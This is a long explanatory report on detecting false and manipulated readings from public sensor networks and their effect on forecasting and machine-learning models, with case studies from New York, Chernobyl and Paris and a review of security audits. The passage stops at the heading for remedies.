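# Detecting false and manipulated data from public sensor networks

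## How public sensor readings reach a learning system, and where they can be falsified

A public sensor network is a set of sensors, often belonging to volunteers or a university, whose owners publish the readings openly. Such networks measure temperature, rainfall, fine dust, radiation, the positions of aircraft or the number of people walking down a street. The instruments are cheap and numerous. In *Automated Quality Assessment of (Citizen) Weather Stations*, Bruns, Riesterer and colleagues (2018) had data for part of south-west Germany in August 2016 from 48 stations of the German weather service and 1,513 on the volunteer platform Wunderground. Forecasters and pollution mappers want the data because the sensors are so close together, but hardly anyone who uses a reading knows the person who supplied it or can be sure that an instrument produced it.

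Wrong readings enter public sensor data by accident and sometimes on purpose. Detecting them means deciding which readings to drop, correct or give less weight before they enter a forecast or a learning system (a program that derives its rules from data). Usually there is little evidence beyond the readings themselves, neighbouring readings and their provenance. Provenance is the record of which device produced a reading, when and where, and how others handled it afterwards.

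### Four networks and what they ask of a contributor

openSenseMap, a platform for environmental readings of any kind, started in 2014 as part of a project at the University of Münster, which still hosts it. Bruch, Bartoschek and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing 10 years of openSenseMap*, put it at more than 15,000 devices and 10,000 users. Its code is open source and anyone may join. According to senseBox's *Step 2*, the registration guide for a sensor kit from the same project, a newcomer confirms an e-mail address and then enters a name for the station, its surroundings and its location. Other makes of hardware are welcome. A secret token can protect the uploads, but senseBox presents it as an option for the owner to switch on, and advises doing so to stop third parties from sending data to the station.

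Sensor.Community, which began as luftdaten.info, is a worldwide network of people who build their own air-quality sensors. It identifies each sensor by a hardware number, which in the usual kit is the identifier of the chip on the circuit board. The sample uploads in the project's programming guide, *EN APIs*, contain this number, a pin number, the software version and the measured values, but no password or signature. The public map uses a separate set of numbers and doesn't show the chip identifiers, but a hardware serial number is still a weak substitute for a secret.

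The OpenSky Network, a Swiss non-profit association, uses receivers run by volunteers to collect ADS-B messages, the radio broadcasts in which aircraft announce their own positions. To add a receiver, a volunteer needs an account on the association's website and a serial number for the receiver, according to *Feeding OpenSky Network*, a hobbyists' guide by sdr-enthusiasts. These details identify the volunteer but not the aircraft. Sciancalepore and Di Pietro (2018) point out in *SOS* that ADS-B messages are sent in clear text without authentication, and that a cheap software-defined radio can transmit invented ones. An honest volunteer with a working receiver may therefore pass on messages from an aircraft that does not exist.

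Unlike all of these, the Melbourne pedestrian counters are run by the city, and the public only reads the results. Fixed devices count passers-by, with hourly counts in the archive and per-minute counts in the live stream. The counters cover only 1.18 per cent of the city's walkable street segments, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026). Strangers cannot sign up to the network, but the counters are still unattended networked devices on public streets.

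An e-mail address, a chip number or a receiver's serial number ties a stream of readings to an account or a device, but none of these alone shows that the instrument is where its owner marked it on the map.

### From the air to the model

A Sensor.Community-type dust sensor on a balcony estimates PM2.5, the mass of particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres in a cubic metre of air. Even when the sensor measures correctly, its reading can mislead if the air at its inlet differs from the surrounding air, as when smoke rises from a barbecue on the balcony below or a person holds something smoky to the inlet. The device can also introduce errors, because humidity can disturb low-cost dust sensors and their parts degrade. The European Commission's *Air pollution data from citizen-operated sensors improved by novel quality control system* (2025) covers both problems. An owner can also change the software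 or replace the sensing part with a list of numbers.

A reading means little without a location, and the recorded location is whatever the owner declared. On PurpleAir, another large air-quality network, the owner also declares whether the sensor is indoors or outdoors. According to PurpleAir's *Sensor WiFi and Registration*, the owner can largely choose the location's name, which need not be the address. If someone moves a sensor from the balcony into the kitchen, it can stay listed as outdoors until somebody corrects the entry.

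The circuit board sends its values over the internet to the network's ingestion point, the server or programming interface that accepts readings. If the connection is unprotected, anyone who can interfere with it can alter the values in transit. Someone with the owner's account, or the identifier used in place of one, can send values without physical access to the sensor. Sensor.Community's server adds the time itself, and according to the guide, contributors should not send one. This prevents contributors from backdating readings, but an old value sent again receives a new time. For city-run counters, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues consider similar points of access: the field bus (the local wiring between devices), the gateway that forwards the data, and the ingestion interface.

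The reading appears on the public feed within minutes, and once a day the network exports its public sensors' readings to an open archive. Somebody with access to the archive can change the record later, which may undermine the detectors as well as the data. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues set their detector's alarm threshold using a period of past counts that they assume to be clean. They concede that nobody can verify this assumption, and that an adversary who reaches the archive defeats the detector's guarantee before the detector runs.

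Quality control comes next: automatic tests that flag, correct or remove implausible readings. Researchers at NILU, the Norwegian institute for air research, built a sequence of such tests called FILTER. They ran it on over 500 million hourly values from Sensor.Community and PurpleAir, according to CitiObs' *FILTER*, a summary from the European project behind the work. The European Commission sets out the five steps:

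1. The value must lie between 0 and 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre.
2. The sensor must not repeat the same value, to within 0.1 micrograms, for eight hours.
3. The value must not be a statistical outlier, such as an extreme spike or a large departure from the averages of the official network.
4. Over 30 days, the sensor must rise and fall with its neighbours within 30 kilometres.
5. The values must be consistent with those of reference stations (calibrated, professionally kept instruments) within the same radius.

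A reading that passes all five tests counts as "high quality" and one that passes the first four as "good quality", so a modeller can choose how strict to be. The framework was built to catch accidental errors caused by poor calibration, local weather, ageing parts and owners who do not follow the maintenance instructions. It may or may not stop someone who knows the tests and falsifies readings to pass them.

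A mapping model usually needs a value for every cell of a regular grid, so the scattered sensor readings have to be interpolated. Inverse-distance weighting gives each cell an average of the surrounding sensors, with nearer ones counting for more. Schneider, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Integrating validated large-scale sensor observations into ML-based PM2.5 mapping* for S-MESH, NILU's learning model for air quality. Kriging instead derives the weights from how closely readings tend to agree at different distances. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used it to produce *Hourly and daily gridded air quality surface concentrations* from Sensor.Community readings from 2018 to 2024. A machine-learning model first adjusted the readings towards those of official stations, and kriging then placed them on a grid with cells of 0.01 degrees, roughly a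 kilometre. The dataset has dimensions for time, latitude, longitude and pollutant but not for the sensor, so someone who trains a model on it cannot tell from a cell's value which sensors it came from.

How far one false reading moves a map depends on the weight it receives. Castell, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Quality control of PM2.5 sensor networks*, combine sensors with a city air-quality model by a method called optimal interpolation. For a single sensor in a single cell the rule reduces to

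$$x_a = x_b + w\,(y - x_b), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

where $x_b$ is the model's own estimate, $y$ the sensor's reading and $x_a$ the value that goes on the map. The two variances express how far the modeller expects the model ($\sigma_b^2$) and the sensor ($\sigma_o^2$) to be wrong. Suppose they are equal. If the model gives 10 micrograms and a false reading gives 50, the map shows 30. The full version of the rule also carries part of the correction into neighbouring cells. There is a good reason to accept this exposure: in a winter trial in the Norwegian city of Kristiansand, adding the sensors cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 4.3 to 2.2 micrograms per cubic metre.

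The path ends at the learning system. Shetty, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of low-cost sensors*, gave the S-MESH model the layer of sensor readings along with weather variables, satellite measurements of airborne particles and the regional forecast from Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme. S-MESH produces daily PM2.5 maps of Central Europe at one-kilometre resolution, and the sensor readings reduced its errors in urban areas by up to 15 to 20 per cent.

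Some weather forecasting models also learn from public station readings. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a model whose main source for conditions near the ground is station readings from hundreds of public and private networks. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute trained the rain model in *Pointwise is Pointless* (2026) partly on readings from privately owned Netatmo stations. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, describes a Norwegian short-range forecasting project that draws on thousands of quality-controlled citizen stations. The project uses "station dropout", a training technique meant to help the model cope when some stations are unavailable. Most forecasters would probably agree that a missing station is easier to handle than one that keeps transmitting false values. Researchers have also estimated retail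 turnover from Melbourne's pedestrian counts, and others have turned the archive of those counts into a public benchmark for forecasting methods.

### Kinds of false reading

A fault is a wrong reading that nobody intended, and faults alone can make predictions worse. When Bruns and colleagues predicted midday temperatures from the official stations only, the average error was 1.12°C. Adding all the Wunderground stations without screening raised it by 12.5 per cent, to 1.26°C. Some sensors were inside buildings, and some were defective and kept repeating the same value. The test covered four days of one summer, so the exact figure may not carry over to other places.

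Physical manipulation changes what a genuine sensor measures, for example by heating a thermometer. Passwords and signatures cannot detect this manipulation, because the device and its messages are authentic. A forged aircraft broadcast is also physical manipulation if one treats the volunteer's receiver as the sensor, because the receiver correctly records a false signal.

A fabricated reading is one that no sensor measured. It may come from a station that exists only as an entry in a database. An attacker can also send it under a real sensor's identity, which is called impersonation, and so take advantage of that sensor's location and record of reliable readings. Stronger identity checks help against impersonation, but do much less against an owner who fabricates readings under a properly registered name.

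In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent contributors. This is a particular danger for neighbour checks, which compare a sensor's readings with others taken nearby at the same time. Agreement among neighbouring stations is good evidence against a station that differs only if the neighbours are independent. If one person controls nine of ten stations and makes them report the same false values, the honest station looks wrong.

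Falsified readings don't have to look unusual. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues criticize much of the research on urban sensing for failing to distinguish unusual readings from attacked ones. A festival crowd, for example, can produce a count that is unprecedented but correct. A replay attack resends a counter's own earlier readings, and whether they stand out depends on how similar the two days were. The paper considers three other attacks. A ramp attack adds a bias that grows slowly to its full size. A scaling attack multiplies every count by a constant. In a coordinated attack, which the paper treats as the dangerous one, the attacker invents a flow of pedestrians through the streets and changes each compromised counter by the amount that flow would have produced there, so the false counts are consistent with one another.

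A filter that removes rare readings will therefore let through false readings carefully made to look ordinary. It will also discard true extremes, which may be the readings that matter most for smoke or flood warnings.

People could have several motives for falsifying sensor readings. Where a bet or an insurance payment depends on a station's reading, someone could profit by changing it. A factory may want nearby dust readings to look low if high ones would bring inspectors, and its opponents may want them to look high. A government might want a radiation map to show nothing alarming, and some people will send nonsense for fun. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026) lists data poisoning and cyberattacks among the growing risks to citizen-science platforms. That is the judgement of a workshop of specialists,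 and it doesn't establish how often people act on each motive.

### Corrupting the training data or the live inputs

False readings can reach a learning system during training or afterward, as input to the finished model. Data poisoning corrupts the training data. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) covers attacks on the inputs to a trained weather model.

NILU's published dataset of air-quality maps, *S-MESH* (2025), comes in three versions that differ in how they use readings from volunteer sensors. The first doesn't use them. The second uses them as the training target, meaning the values the model learns to reproduce. The third uses them as an input and takes its training target from official stations.

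Suppose someone inflates the readings in one town, and the false readings pass quality control. In the second version, the model learns during training to associate that town's satellite and weather data with more dust than was really there. It may then repeat the mistake wherever similar conditions occur, including places with no sensors. The error can outlast the false readings by years. But false readings that arrive after training have no effect until someone retrains the model.

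In the third version, a false reading changes the map for the day it describes, mostly near the sensor that sent it, and the map recovers once the false readings stop. Training offers some protection, since the model would probably learn to give less weight to a layer of sensor readings that often disagreed with the official stations. An attacker can avoid this by sending honest readings until training ends. Shetty and colleagues found the third version consistently more accurate than the other two, so designers who want accuracy have reason to choose the version that remains exposed to each day's readings.

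False readings can enter a learning system both as inputs and as training data. In ObsCast, station readings are inputs to the part that estimates present conditions and to the part that forecasts, and they are also the training labels for the first part. Detectors that learn from data have the same weakness. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues cite work in which researchers poisoned the calculation that sets a detector's alarm threshold.

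The defender also has more time to check a training archive than a live forecast's input. Someone can compare the archive with official records or investigate a suspicious station before it is used, but a live forecast cannot wait for these checks. Bruns and colleagues make this point about ordinary faults in weather data. Experts can clean historical data, though this takes a great deal of work, but the approach is not practical in real time.

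## Reported cases of false or suspect readings

Suspected falsifications of public sensor data seldom leave enough evidence for outsiders to examine. Three exceptions involved radiation readings around New York in 2024 and at Chernobyl in 2022, and temperature readings at a Paris airport in 2026. The New York readings came from a volunteer network, and the others from official instruments. The Chernobyl and Paris cases therefore can't show how often volunteers' data are wrong, but they do show what kinds of evidence raise suspicion and how hard it is to prove falsification.

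### Radiation around New York, December 2024

GQ Electronics, a company in Seattle, makes Geiger counters for the public and runs an online world map where owners can upload their readings. The map shows the number of ionizing events a counter registers per minute. In *Anatomy of a Nuclear Scare*, the journalist Kim Zetter gives 5 to 60 counts per minute as the normal range and says levels up to about 150 are still generally considered safe.

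In December 2024, people in New Jersey and New York reported unexplained drones in the night sky. From about 11 December, posts about high readings on the GQ map circulated on social media. The first readings were only slightly raised, at about 200 counts per minute. Soon the map showed 1,048 in the Bronx and between 500 and 1,000 elsewhere in New York State. By 16 December it showed 178,173 in Utica and 90,210 near Trump Tower.

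On 13 December the founder of a drone company posted a video suggesting that the drones might be looking for a stray Soviet nuclear weapon. He didn't mention radiation, but as the theory spread, other people soon linked it to the spikes in radiation readings. Three days later Gordon Chang, a lawyer who writes about China, cited the spikes as fact in interviews with Forbes and Fox News, and the Forbes interview drew more than a million views. A few users looked for a matching rise in official data and found none.

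Zetter asked Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who has studied radiation monitors for years, to look at how the map accepted readings. The map required an account number and a device number, which anyone could get by registering, with or without a Geiger counter. Its links also displayed these numbers for existing contributors, so a stranger could impersonate a real station as easily as invent one. The procedure did not verify that a counter existed or stood where the map placed it, and evidently no upper limit blocked a value of 178,173.

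The size of the high readings was one clue, and the map's records provided another. Clicking on a reading normally brought up the contributor's name or device number and a link to earlier uploads, but many of the high readings lacked one or the other. Members of GQ's user forum pointed out the spikes, and on 18 December a user called ZLM, who appeared to work for the company, wrote that the company had removed the false data and switched off uploads. Discussion of the spikes faded as people noticed that the readings were gone.

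The company later restored uploads, and in early 2025 Zetter found that anyone could still register and send false data, although a warning now scrolled across the top of the map. Reversemode's *Addressing the Exploitation of Radiation Fear*, a guide on Santamarta's blog, reproduces the warning, which says that the site will "follow no verification of measurements" and that readers should turn to government sources such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's network. Santamarta told Zetter that restricting uploads to genuine counters would require substantial changes to the counters, although the company could at least have protected existing accounts. The disclaimer may help people looking at the map, but it does not help programs that collect the readings.

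Nobody has established who uploaded the readings or why. Zetter considers whether it was a joke, an attempt to cause panic or a demonstration of the map's weakness. False readings also appeared outside the United States, which might mean several people had discovered the same trick. Santamarta calls it a disinformation campaign, but this is hard to support without the company's upload records, and the company did not answer Zetter's questions.

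The evidence is also stronger for some readings than for others. No plausible source of radiation explains the Utica figure. The Bronx reading of 1,048 counts per minute is less clear on its own, since a genuine counter beside an old watch with radium paint might register that many. A ceiling of 1,000 would have blocked the Utica and Trump Tower readings and, narrowly, the Bronx one, but let through the readings of around 200 that began the episode.

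### Real readings taken for a bomb

Another radiation rumour from the same month was based on accurate data. On 16 December 2024 Israel struck a weapons depot in Syria, and official detectors across Cyprus recorded short rises in gamma radiation that day. Someone found these on the European Union's public monitoring service and took them as evidence of a nuclear bomb. India.com published the story on 24 December.

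Santamarta compared the radiation record with rainfall over the whole week, not just the day of the strike. The short rises followed the rain, including on days with no bombing nearby. Radon, a radioactive gas, seeps out of the ground and decays into other radioactive substances that drift in the air until rain washes them down to the level of the detectors. Two of these substances, lead-214 and bismuth-214, emit gamma rays and have half-lives of less than half an hour, so the reading rises and soon falls again. The rises over Cyprus lasted less than an hour, whereas fallout from a bomb would have persisted.

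Deleting the Cypriot readings because of the rumour would have removed correct measurements. The rain record supports the readings because it came from different instruments and supplied a physical cause. The readings were unusual, coincided with a dramatic event and led people to false conclusions, but none of this shows whether the instruments worked.

### The Chernobyl spikes, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, Russian troops entered the exclusion zone around the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The state enterprise Ecocentre ran a network of 66 working gamma detectors there. These professional, battery-powered instruments sent their measurements by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl, where a server processed them for a public map. SaveEcoBot, a service of the Ukrainian organization SaveDnipro, republished the readings from that map.

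That evening the map began to show sharp rises. By the next morning the highest reading was 93 microsieverts per hour, at a station inside the plant. (The microsievert measures the potential effect of radiation on the body.) According to Militarnyi's *In the Chernobyl exclusion zone, which was previously occupied by Russian troops*, the Ukrainian parliament's press service announced that many stations had exceeded their alarm levels and that the fighting made it impossible to establish why. Within about an hour, the nuclear regulator passed on an explanation from Ecocentre's experts that heavy military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil. The regulator sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures from six stations, with a maximum of 9.46 microsieverts per hour, but left out three stations at the plant that had already passed 50. The IAEA judged that the reported levels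 posed no danger to the public.

#### Why dust does not explain them

Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) argue against the dust explanation in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*. They calculated how much a detector's reading could rise if vehicles disturbed the ground around it. They chose every assumption to favour the dust explanation, supposing that all of the top three centimetres of soil within 50 metres went into the air, stayed there for an hour and blocked none of the radiation. The calculated reading rose to only 2.2 times its normal level, or 3 times if the detector stood on a concrete base. The largest recorded rise was about 576-fold, at a station on a minor road that leads to only two places.

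Santamarta reached the same conclusion by another route in Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?*, the web version of a paper he presented in 2023. He split the dose rate at a station into a part from the ground and a part from the air:

$$H = H_{\text{ground}} + H_{\text{air}}$$

The ground at the Buryakovka station normally produces a dose rate of about 2.7 microsieverts per hour. The spike reached 52.7, so material in the air would have had to supply the other 50. The main source of gamma radiation in the area is caesium-137, most of it in the top layer of soil, according to SaveEcoBot's *Radiological Situation in the Chornobyl Exclusion Zone*. Santamarta estimated from the IAEA's soil measurements and the dust raised by digging that the air could have held about 0.03 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per cubic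 metre. During the forest fires of 2020, filter measurements at another station showed about a third of that concentration, and the dose rate there never exceeded 1.5 microsieverts per hour that year. Three times as much caesium could not plausibly have added 50 microsieverts per hour.

Santamarta points to video of damp roads, which would hold dust down, while Wood and colleagues found no record of rain or snow since 20 February and assumed dry, sandy soil. Dust does not explain the readings even if the soil was dry.

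A leak from the plant doesn't explain the spikes any better. Readings should have risen first near the plant and then spread with the wind, but the spikes were scattered, with unaffected detectors among them. Dust or leaked material would also have settled on the ground and kept emitting radiation, but when 55 detectors came back online between 28 February and 2 March, they all showed their normal levels.

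#### The case for fabrication

Santamarta's positive evidence is the timing of the spikes. He counted 63 spikes at 42 stations, with only 13 different timestamps among them. In one case, ten stations spiked at the same minute, though some were many kilometres apart. The first batch came at 20:40 on 24 February, ten minutes after the time at which the regulator declared that it had lost control of the zone's nuclear facilities, and hours after the convoys had passed through.

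It is even harder to explain why most stations stopped transmitting after their readings spiked in February 2022. The detectors normally report once an hour, but when the dose rate passes a set level, they switch to an emergency mode and report every two minutes. Santamarta could check how this looks in the data because technicians had calibrated the detectors in November 2020 by exposing them to a strong radioactive source. During that calibration, one station reached 124 microsieverts per hour and kept transmitting every few minutes, as designed. The public map kept showing each station's last reading, so a single high value left a red dot in place for hours.

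The record of the Pozharne Depo station, near the plant, shows the pattern with one ordinary reading in the middle of it:

| Time | Reading (microsieverts per hour) |
|---|---|
| 24 February, 20:00 | 1.76 |
| 24 February, 20:40 | 8.79 |
| 24 February, 21:00 | 1.76 |
| 24 February, 21:50 | 9.46 |
| 25 February, 10:50 | 32.3 |

The two normal values fall exactly on the hour, when a detector in its ordinary mode would report, but the high values do not. In Santamarta's reconstruction, software on the server inserted the spikes and then blocked the genuine readings that continued to arrive, but failed to block the one at 21:00.

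Seventeen stations recorded two spikes, and the second was higher at all of them. If the order had been random and independent at each station, the probability of this would be about 1 in 131,000. But the stations may well not have been independent. Any common cause that grew stronger overnight would produce the same order, so the pattern is evidence against unrelated faults but little evidence either way about intent.

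A separate network inside the power plant provides better evidence. Its operators stayed at their posts during the occupation, and it recorded nothing abnormal, even near Ecocentre stations that were showing spikes. Ecocentre's report on the six stations also conflicts with the public feed. The report listed 3.46 microsieverts per hour for Yanov Station, but the feed never showed that value and kept showing about 0.6. Santamarta does not explain the discrepancy.

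The count of 13 timestamps depends on when the Chapaievka station recorded its first spike. Wood and colleagues put it at 12:30 on 24 February, while Santamarta puts what appears to be the same reading at 23:30. If the earlier time were right, there would be a fourteenth timestamp, and the spikes would have begun well before the regulator lost control. Santamarta's time is better supported, because he prints the stored record with its time. Wood and colleagues also count 39 affected stations to Santamarta's 42, probably because he found three more in the data of a second website that had copied the Ecocentre map.

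#### Malfunction, interference and the regulator's later view

France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, suggested a technical malfunction early on. Wood and colleagues proposed more specifically that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals, which could explain why the spikes formed no sensible pattern on the map. They note in support that the detector at Slavutych, which is connected by cable, showed no rise. They present this as a hypothesis and do not explain how a disrupted signal would produce a higher reading. Santamarta thinks the hypothesis is extremely unlikely because the radio messages are digital and contain checksums, which let the receiver reject damaged messages. Interference should therefore produce gaps in the data rather than dozens of well-formed false values in batches.

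That objection is strong against accidental interference, but it does not rule out an error in the server's own software, which could also give many stations the same timestamp. Santamarta considers malicious software the simplest explanation but names no culprit. He searched for traces of such a program with another researcher's help and found none. He calls the readings "plausibly fabricated", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

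The regulator has since come to doubt that dust caused the spikes. Balashevska and colleagues published *Preliminary assessment of the radiological consequences of the hostile military occupation* in September 2023, after an international mission led by the regulator surveyed the zone, including places where detectors had spiked. Santamarta's Reversemode post, *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'*, summarizes the result. The team found radiation at about the same level as before the invasion and called the dust theory "barely plausible", but did not say what had caused the spikes. The post's title may therefore suggest more agreement than there is, because an abnormal origin could be an attack or a malfunction.

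The server and the detectors' internal memory might have settled the matter. The server disappeared during the occupation, as the head of the zone's administration confirmed in April 2022. The detectors store their last 12,800 hourly measurements, about 17 months' worth, so reading their memory in the summer of 2022 would probably have shown whether they had measured the spikes. Wood and colleagues asked for this check, but Santamarta knows of no attempt to do it, and new measurements will have overwritten the old ones by now.

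SaveEcoBot copied the official readings. Wood and colleagues and Santamarta both checked its figures against the official ones and found that they matched. Anyone who saw the same spike on both sites might have mistaken the copy for independent confirmation. Ecocentre's own site went offline around 25 or 26 February, and without SaveEcoBot's copies there would have been little data to analyse.

### Temperature jumps at a Paris airport, April 2026

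On 6 and 15 April 2026, the official temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped, but nearby stations recorded no such jump. The suspected motive was money, since bets on the airport's temperature paid out on Polymarket, an American platform for betting on future events. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint.

A thermometer is an easy target if a bet depends on the day's highest temperature. A few minutes of warm air are enough to change the result because a maximum, unlike an average, isn't affected by lower readings during the rest of the day. Someone could do this with a heat source and without touching any software, which would be the simplest form of physical manipulation.

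The neighbouring stations recorded no similar jumps, which rules out a warm spell over the whole district. Hot tarmac or jet exhaust at the airport could still be an innocent explanation, as could a failing sensor or a loose connection. Two jumps within ten days make a single freak gust less likely, but a recurring fault could explain both.

The existence of winning bets proves very little, because somebody wins whenever a market pays out, whatever caused the temperature reading. It would be stronger evidence if the same person had won on both days, had placed unusually large bets on an outcome that the forecasts made improbable, or had placed them shortly before the jump. Investigators would want to compare the times of the bets with the minute-by-minute temperature record and any camera footage of the instrument. The complaint is an allegation, and neither it nor the payouts establish what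 caused the jumps.

Polymarket is now in court in France over the blocking of its site. The gambling regulator, which considers the platform's activity illegal, had the site blocked in July 2026, and the company announced a legal challenge in August, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). A ruling on the block would not decide what happened at the airport. A wider worry is that such markets give people a reason to bring about the events they bet on. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) mentions accusations in several countries that range from insider dealing to the temptation to start fires, and warming a thermometer would be much easier than starting a fire and harder to notice.

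### Which cases come to light

Only the New York case comes close to being settled. People sent fabricated readings to a public map, the map displayed them, and they reached an audience of millions. This shows that the danger is real. The Chernobyl case remains a well-argued suspicion and the Paris case an allegation, so neither counts as a confirmed attack.

Cases like these are not enough to estimate how common such falsification is. Suppose people falsify public readings $N$ times and each attempt has a probability $p$ of becoming known. The expected number of known cases is $pN$. Three known cases would be consistent with six attempts if $p = 1/2$, or with 3,000 attempts if $p = 1/1000$. The reports provide no basis for estimating $p$, and nobody has published a count of the readings that were investigated and found to be honest.

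The known cases are also unrepresentative. Each involved a sudden jump and something people were already watching: a drone scare, an invasion or a bet. A false reading that made a street look slightly cleaner than it was would have attracted no journalist. Even at Chernobyl, with much of Europe looking at the map, the official explanation stood publicly for weeks, and Santamarta took up the question only when a nuclear scientist wrote to him months later. He also examined the New York map and identified the rain over Cyprus. Because so much of the record depends on one person's curiosity, the number of known cases probably reflects how few people are looking as much as how often people falsify data.

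The same selection distorts the list of clues. Impossible values, missing upload histories, neighbouring sensors that registered nothing and batches of identical timestamps exposed these cases. A patient forger who kept the false values ordinary could avoid all of these clues and evade a detector built around them. Zetter asks what would have happened in New York if the manipulation had been more sophisticated. It is quite possible that somebody has already tried this elsewhere and that the readings are still in an archive, marked as good.

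## Security audits and proof of where a reading came from

A security audit can find a weakness before anyone has exploited it. Researchers buy a sensor, watch what it sends and test how the server responds. But an audit can't show how often people exploit the weakness, and its findings go out of date once the operator fixes it.

### The 2018 audit of an air-quality network

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security and Data Integrity of Low-Cost Sensor Networks*, examined one of the largest low-cost air-quality networks, which they call "a.com" to hide the company's name. They knew of no earlier published security analysis of such a network. They tested only sensors they had bought from the company.

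The sensors sent their messages unencrypted, so anyone who intercepted one could read it. The server identified each sensor only by its MAC address, the hardware number of its network chip. These addresses are not secret, and manufacturers assign them from known ranges. The server also responded differently to valid and invalid addresses, which would have let an attacker confirm a correct guess. The messages included nothing the server could use to check whether someone had changed a reading in transit.

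The company was stricter about registration. To put a sensor on the map, the owner had to give the e-mail address used for the purchase. But this requirement did not restrict who could send readings on behalf of a sensor already on the map.

Luo and colleagues then falsified the readings of their own sensors. The true air-quality index was around 0, and they aimed for 151, which counts as unhealthy on the US scale. When they altered the messages between the sensor and the server, the map showed a steady false value because the genuine readings never arrived. When they sent fabricated readings while the sensor kept sending genuine ones, the server averaged the two. The result fell short of 151 and fluctuated, which might have made the owner suspicious. A more careful version of this attack removed almost all of the fluctuation, so checking for unsteady readings would catch only the cruder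 version.

They reported the weaknesses to the company and were working with it to fix them when the paper appeared. Their findings therefore describe the network as it was in 2018.

### Why the merging rule matters

The network's chart showed the average of everything that had arrived under a sensor's identity in the previous ten minutes. This is a sensible way to smooth out noise as long as each identity belongs to one device. Suppose a genuine sensor reports 5 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre and an impostor reports 55 under the same identity. If both send equally often, the chart shows

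$$\frac{5 + 55}{2} = 30,$$

a value that neither of them sent. It is also closer to the neighbouring sensors than 55 would be, so a neighbour check is less likely to flag it. If the impostor sent four messages for every genuine one, the average would rise to 45. The rule gives most weight to whoever sends most often.

A limit of one message per interval would remove that advantage. If the server kept whichever message arrived first, the chart would show 5 or 55 but never 30. If each arrived first half the time, the daily average would still be 30, but the line would jump between two levels, which a simple program could detect. However, an impostor whose message always arrived first would block all of the genuine sensor's readings.

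The server could also raise an alarm when two different readings arrive under one identity in the same interval. It would have no way to identify the genuine one, but it could withhold both. For most forecasts, the resulting gap does less harm than a false 30. Genuine sensors sometimes resend a message after a dropped connection, so the alarm would have to ignore exact copies. An impostor could still silence a station by deliberately triggering the alarm. The alarm would also miss fabricated readings if the genuine sensor were offline, or if somebody altered its messages on the way instead of adding new ones.

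If each device has a secret key, the server can reject the impostor's reading of 55, and the chart shows the correct value of 5. The server can do this even when the genuine sensor is offline. The key doesn't help if the impostor has copied it or if the sensor's owner is the one sending 55.

### Later audits and repairs

Some of the same researchers later audited PurpleAir by name, this time examining its firmware, the software stored on the device. In *Microcontroller Based IoT System Firmware Security*, Gao, Luo and colleagues mention that they had already broken the same device's data integrity, so PurpleAir was very probably the unnamed network of 2018. The device downloaded updates over an unencrypted connection without checking that they came from the company. Its main chip also had no hardware protection, so a person holding the device could replace the firmware or read the owner's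 Wi-Fi password.

Altered firmware is a more serious problem than a copied MAC address because the device would send fabricated readings from its registered location under its own identity. Encrypting the connection would not prevent this, since the readings would be false before they were encrypted. PurpleAir was cooperating with the researchers when they wrote their paper.

Outsiders can see only part of what PurpleAir has changed since then. In *Firmware updates should be downloaded securely*, a thread on the company's user forum, a customer reported that a device's log showed that the device now sent readings over an encrypted connection but still downloaded updates over an unencrypted one. The company replied that older sensors needed the unencrypted connection and that it could look into encrypting updates. An unencrypted download can be safe if the device verifies a signature on the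 file, but the company did not say whether its sensors do this. PurpleAir states elsewhere that updates come only from its own server and only when the sensor requests one. This protects the sensor only if it verifies that it is connected to PurpleAir's server, a check that Gao and colleagues found missing. Outsiders also cannot easily tell when any flaw was fixed. When Warren asked for a list of firmware changes in *Firmware release notes, and update push frequency?*, the company answered that it had not published one but would start to.

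In a public discussion that began in April 2018, a user reported that anyone could upload readings to anyone else's openSenseMap station, because the website displayed the only identifiers needed (nobodyinperson, *Authentication on Measurement Upload*, 2018). A maintainer confirmed this and said the team was looking for a solution. Compulsory authentication would have cut off every station already in use, and the simplest boards lacked the computing power to encrypt their traffic. Another user suggested keeping the existing identifiers for uploads and showing new ones to the public. This would have required no changes to the stations, but the old identifiers had been public for years and could hardly be made secret again.

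openSenseMap later introduced the optional upload token. Once an owner switches it on, the platform rejects direct uploads that do not include it, according to senseBox, and the owner can replace a token that has leaked. Stations whose owners leave the option off presumably remain as open as they were in 2018.

SatNOGS, an open-source project in which volunteers collect radio signals from satellites, may have started requiring credentials for uploads. A volunteer's upload program stopped working around 1 April 2026, and the forum post *Apr-2026* (2026) reports that the server now responded with a request for credentials. The third-party upload code for Sensor.Community on Docs.rs includes a contact address as well as the station number, but still no key.

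Security was still neglected in 2024, according to the project poster *A Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Air Quality Monitoring System with Low-cost Sensors* by Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024). Yu and Fu had a stake in the problem because they had worked on the 2018 audit and were developing a more secure sensor, but the slow repairs elsewhere support their claim.

### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

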